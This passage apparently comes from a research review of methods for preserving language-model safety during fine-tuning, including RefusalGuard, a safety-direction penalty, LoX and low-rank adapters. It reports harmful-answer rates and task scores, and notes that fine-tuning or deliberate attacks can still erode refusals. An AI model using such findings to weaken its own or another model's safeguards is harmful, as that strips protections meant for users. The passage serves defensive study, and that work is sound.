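The RefusalGuard rows compare RefusalGuard with a low-rank adapter, so the differences reflect both the penalty and a different training method. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri tested the penalty separately in their experiments with harmful examples. A moderate penalty reduced harmful answers from 41% to 12% and the task score from 78.1% to 77.2%. A penalty five times as strong reduced harmful answers to 7% but lowered the task score to 74.9%.

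The task scores for the safety-direction penalty are from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Scores on competition mathematics rose in the 7B model and fell slightly in the 3B model. The penalty also reduced the share of the 7B model's answers with written-out reasoning from 60% to 18%, so it seems to have restored safety partly by suppressing behaviour the model learned from the training data.

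The choice of layers also mattered. In the 3B model, penalising seven layers left harmful answers at 18.7%, because activations still moved along the safety direction in later layers. Extending the penalty to 14 layers cut the rate to 10.0%, but in the 7B model, extending it from five layers to nine raised the rate from 11.3% to 19.3%. Fine-tuning can therefore still weaken safety through changes the penalty doesn't cover, much as new harmful latents appeared when Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised the original ones.

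LoX was less reliable on other models and data. With Mistral-7B, it only reduced the rate of harmful answers after one kind of instruction training from 69% to 66%. With a Llama model that had less safety training, it raised the rate after one deliberate attack from 69% to 81%. Strengthening the safety components too much also made models produce meaningless text.

Low-rank adapters sometimes protect safety without any special penalty. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless examples, the model gave harmful answers to 2% of requests with an adapter and 75% with full fine-tuning. But with 5,000 examples, the adapter's rate rose to 45%.
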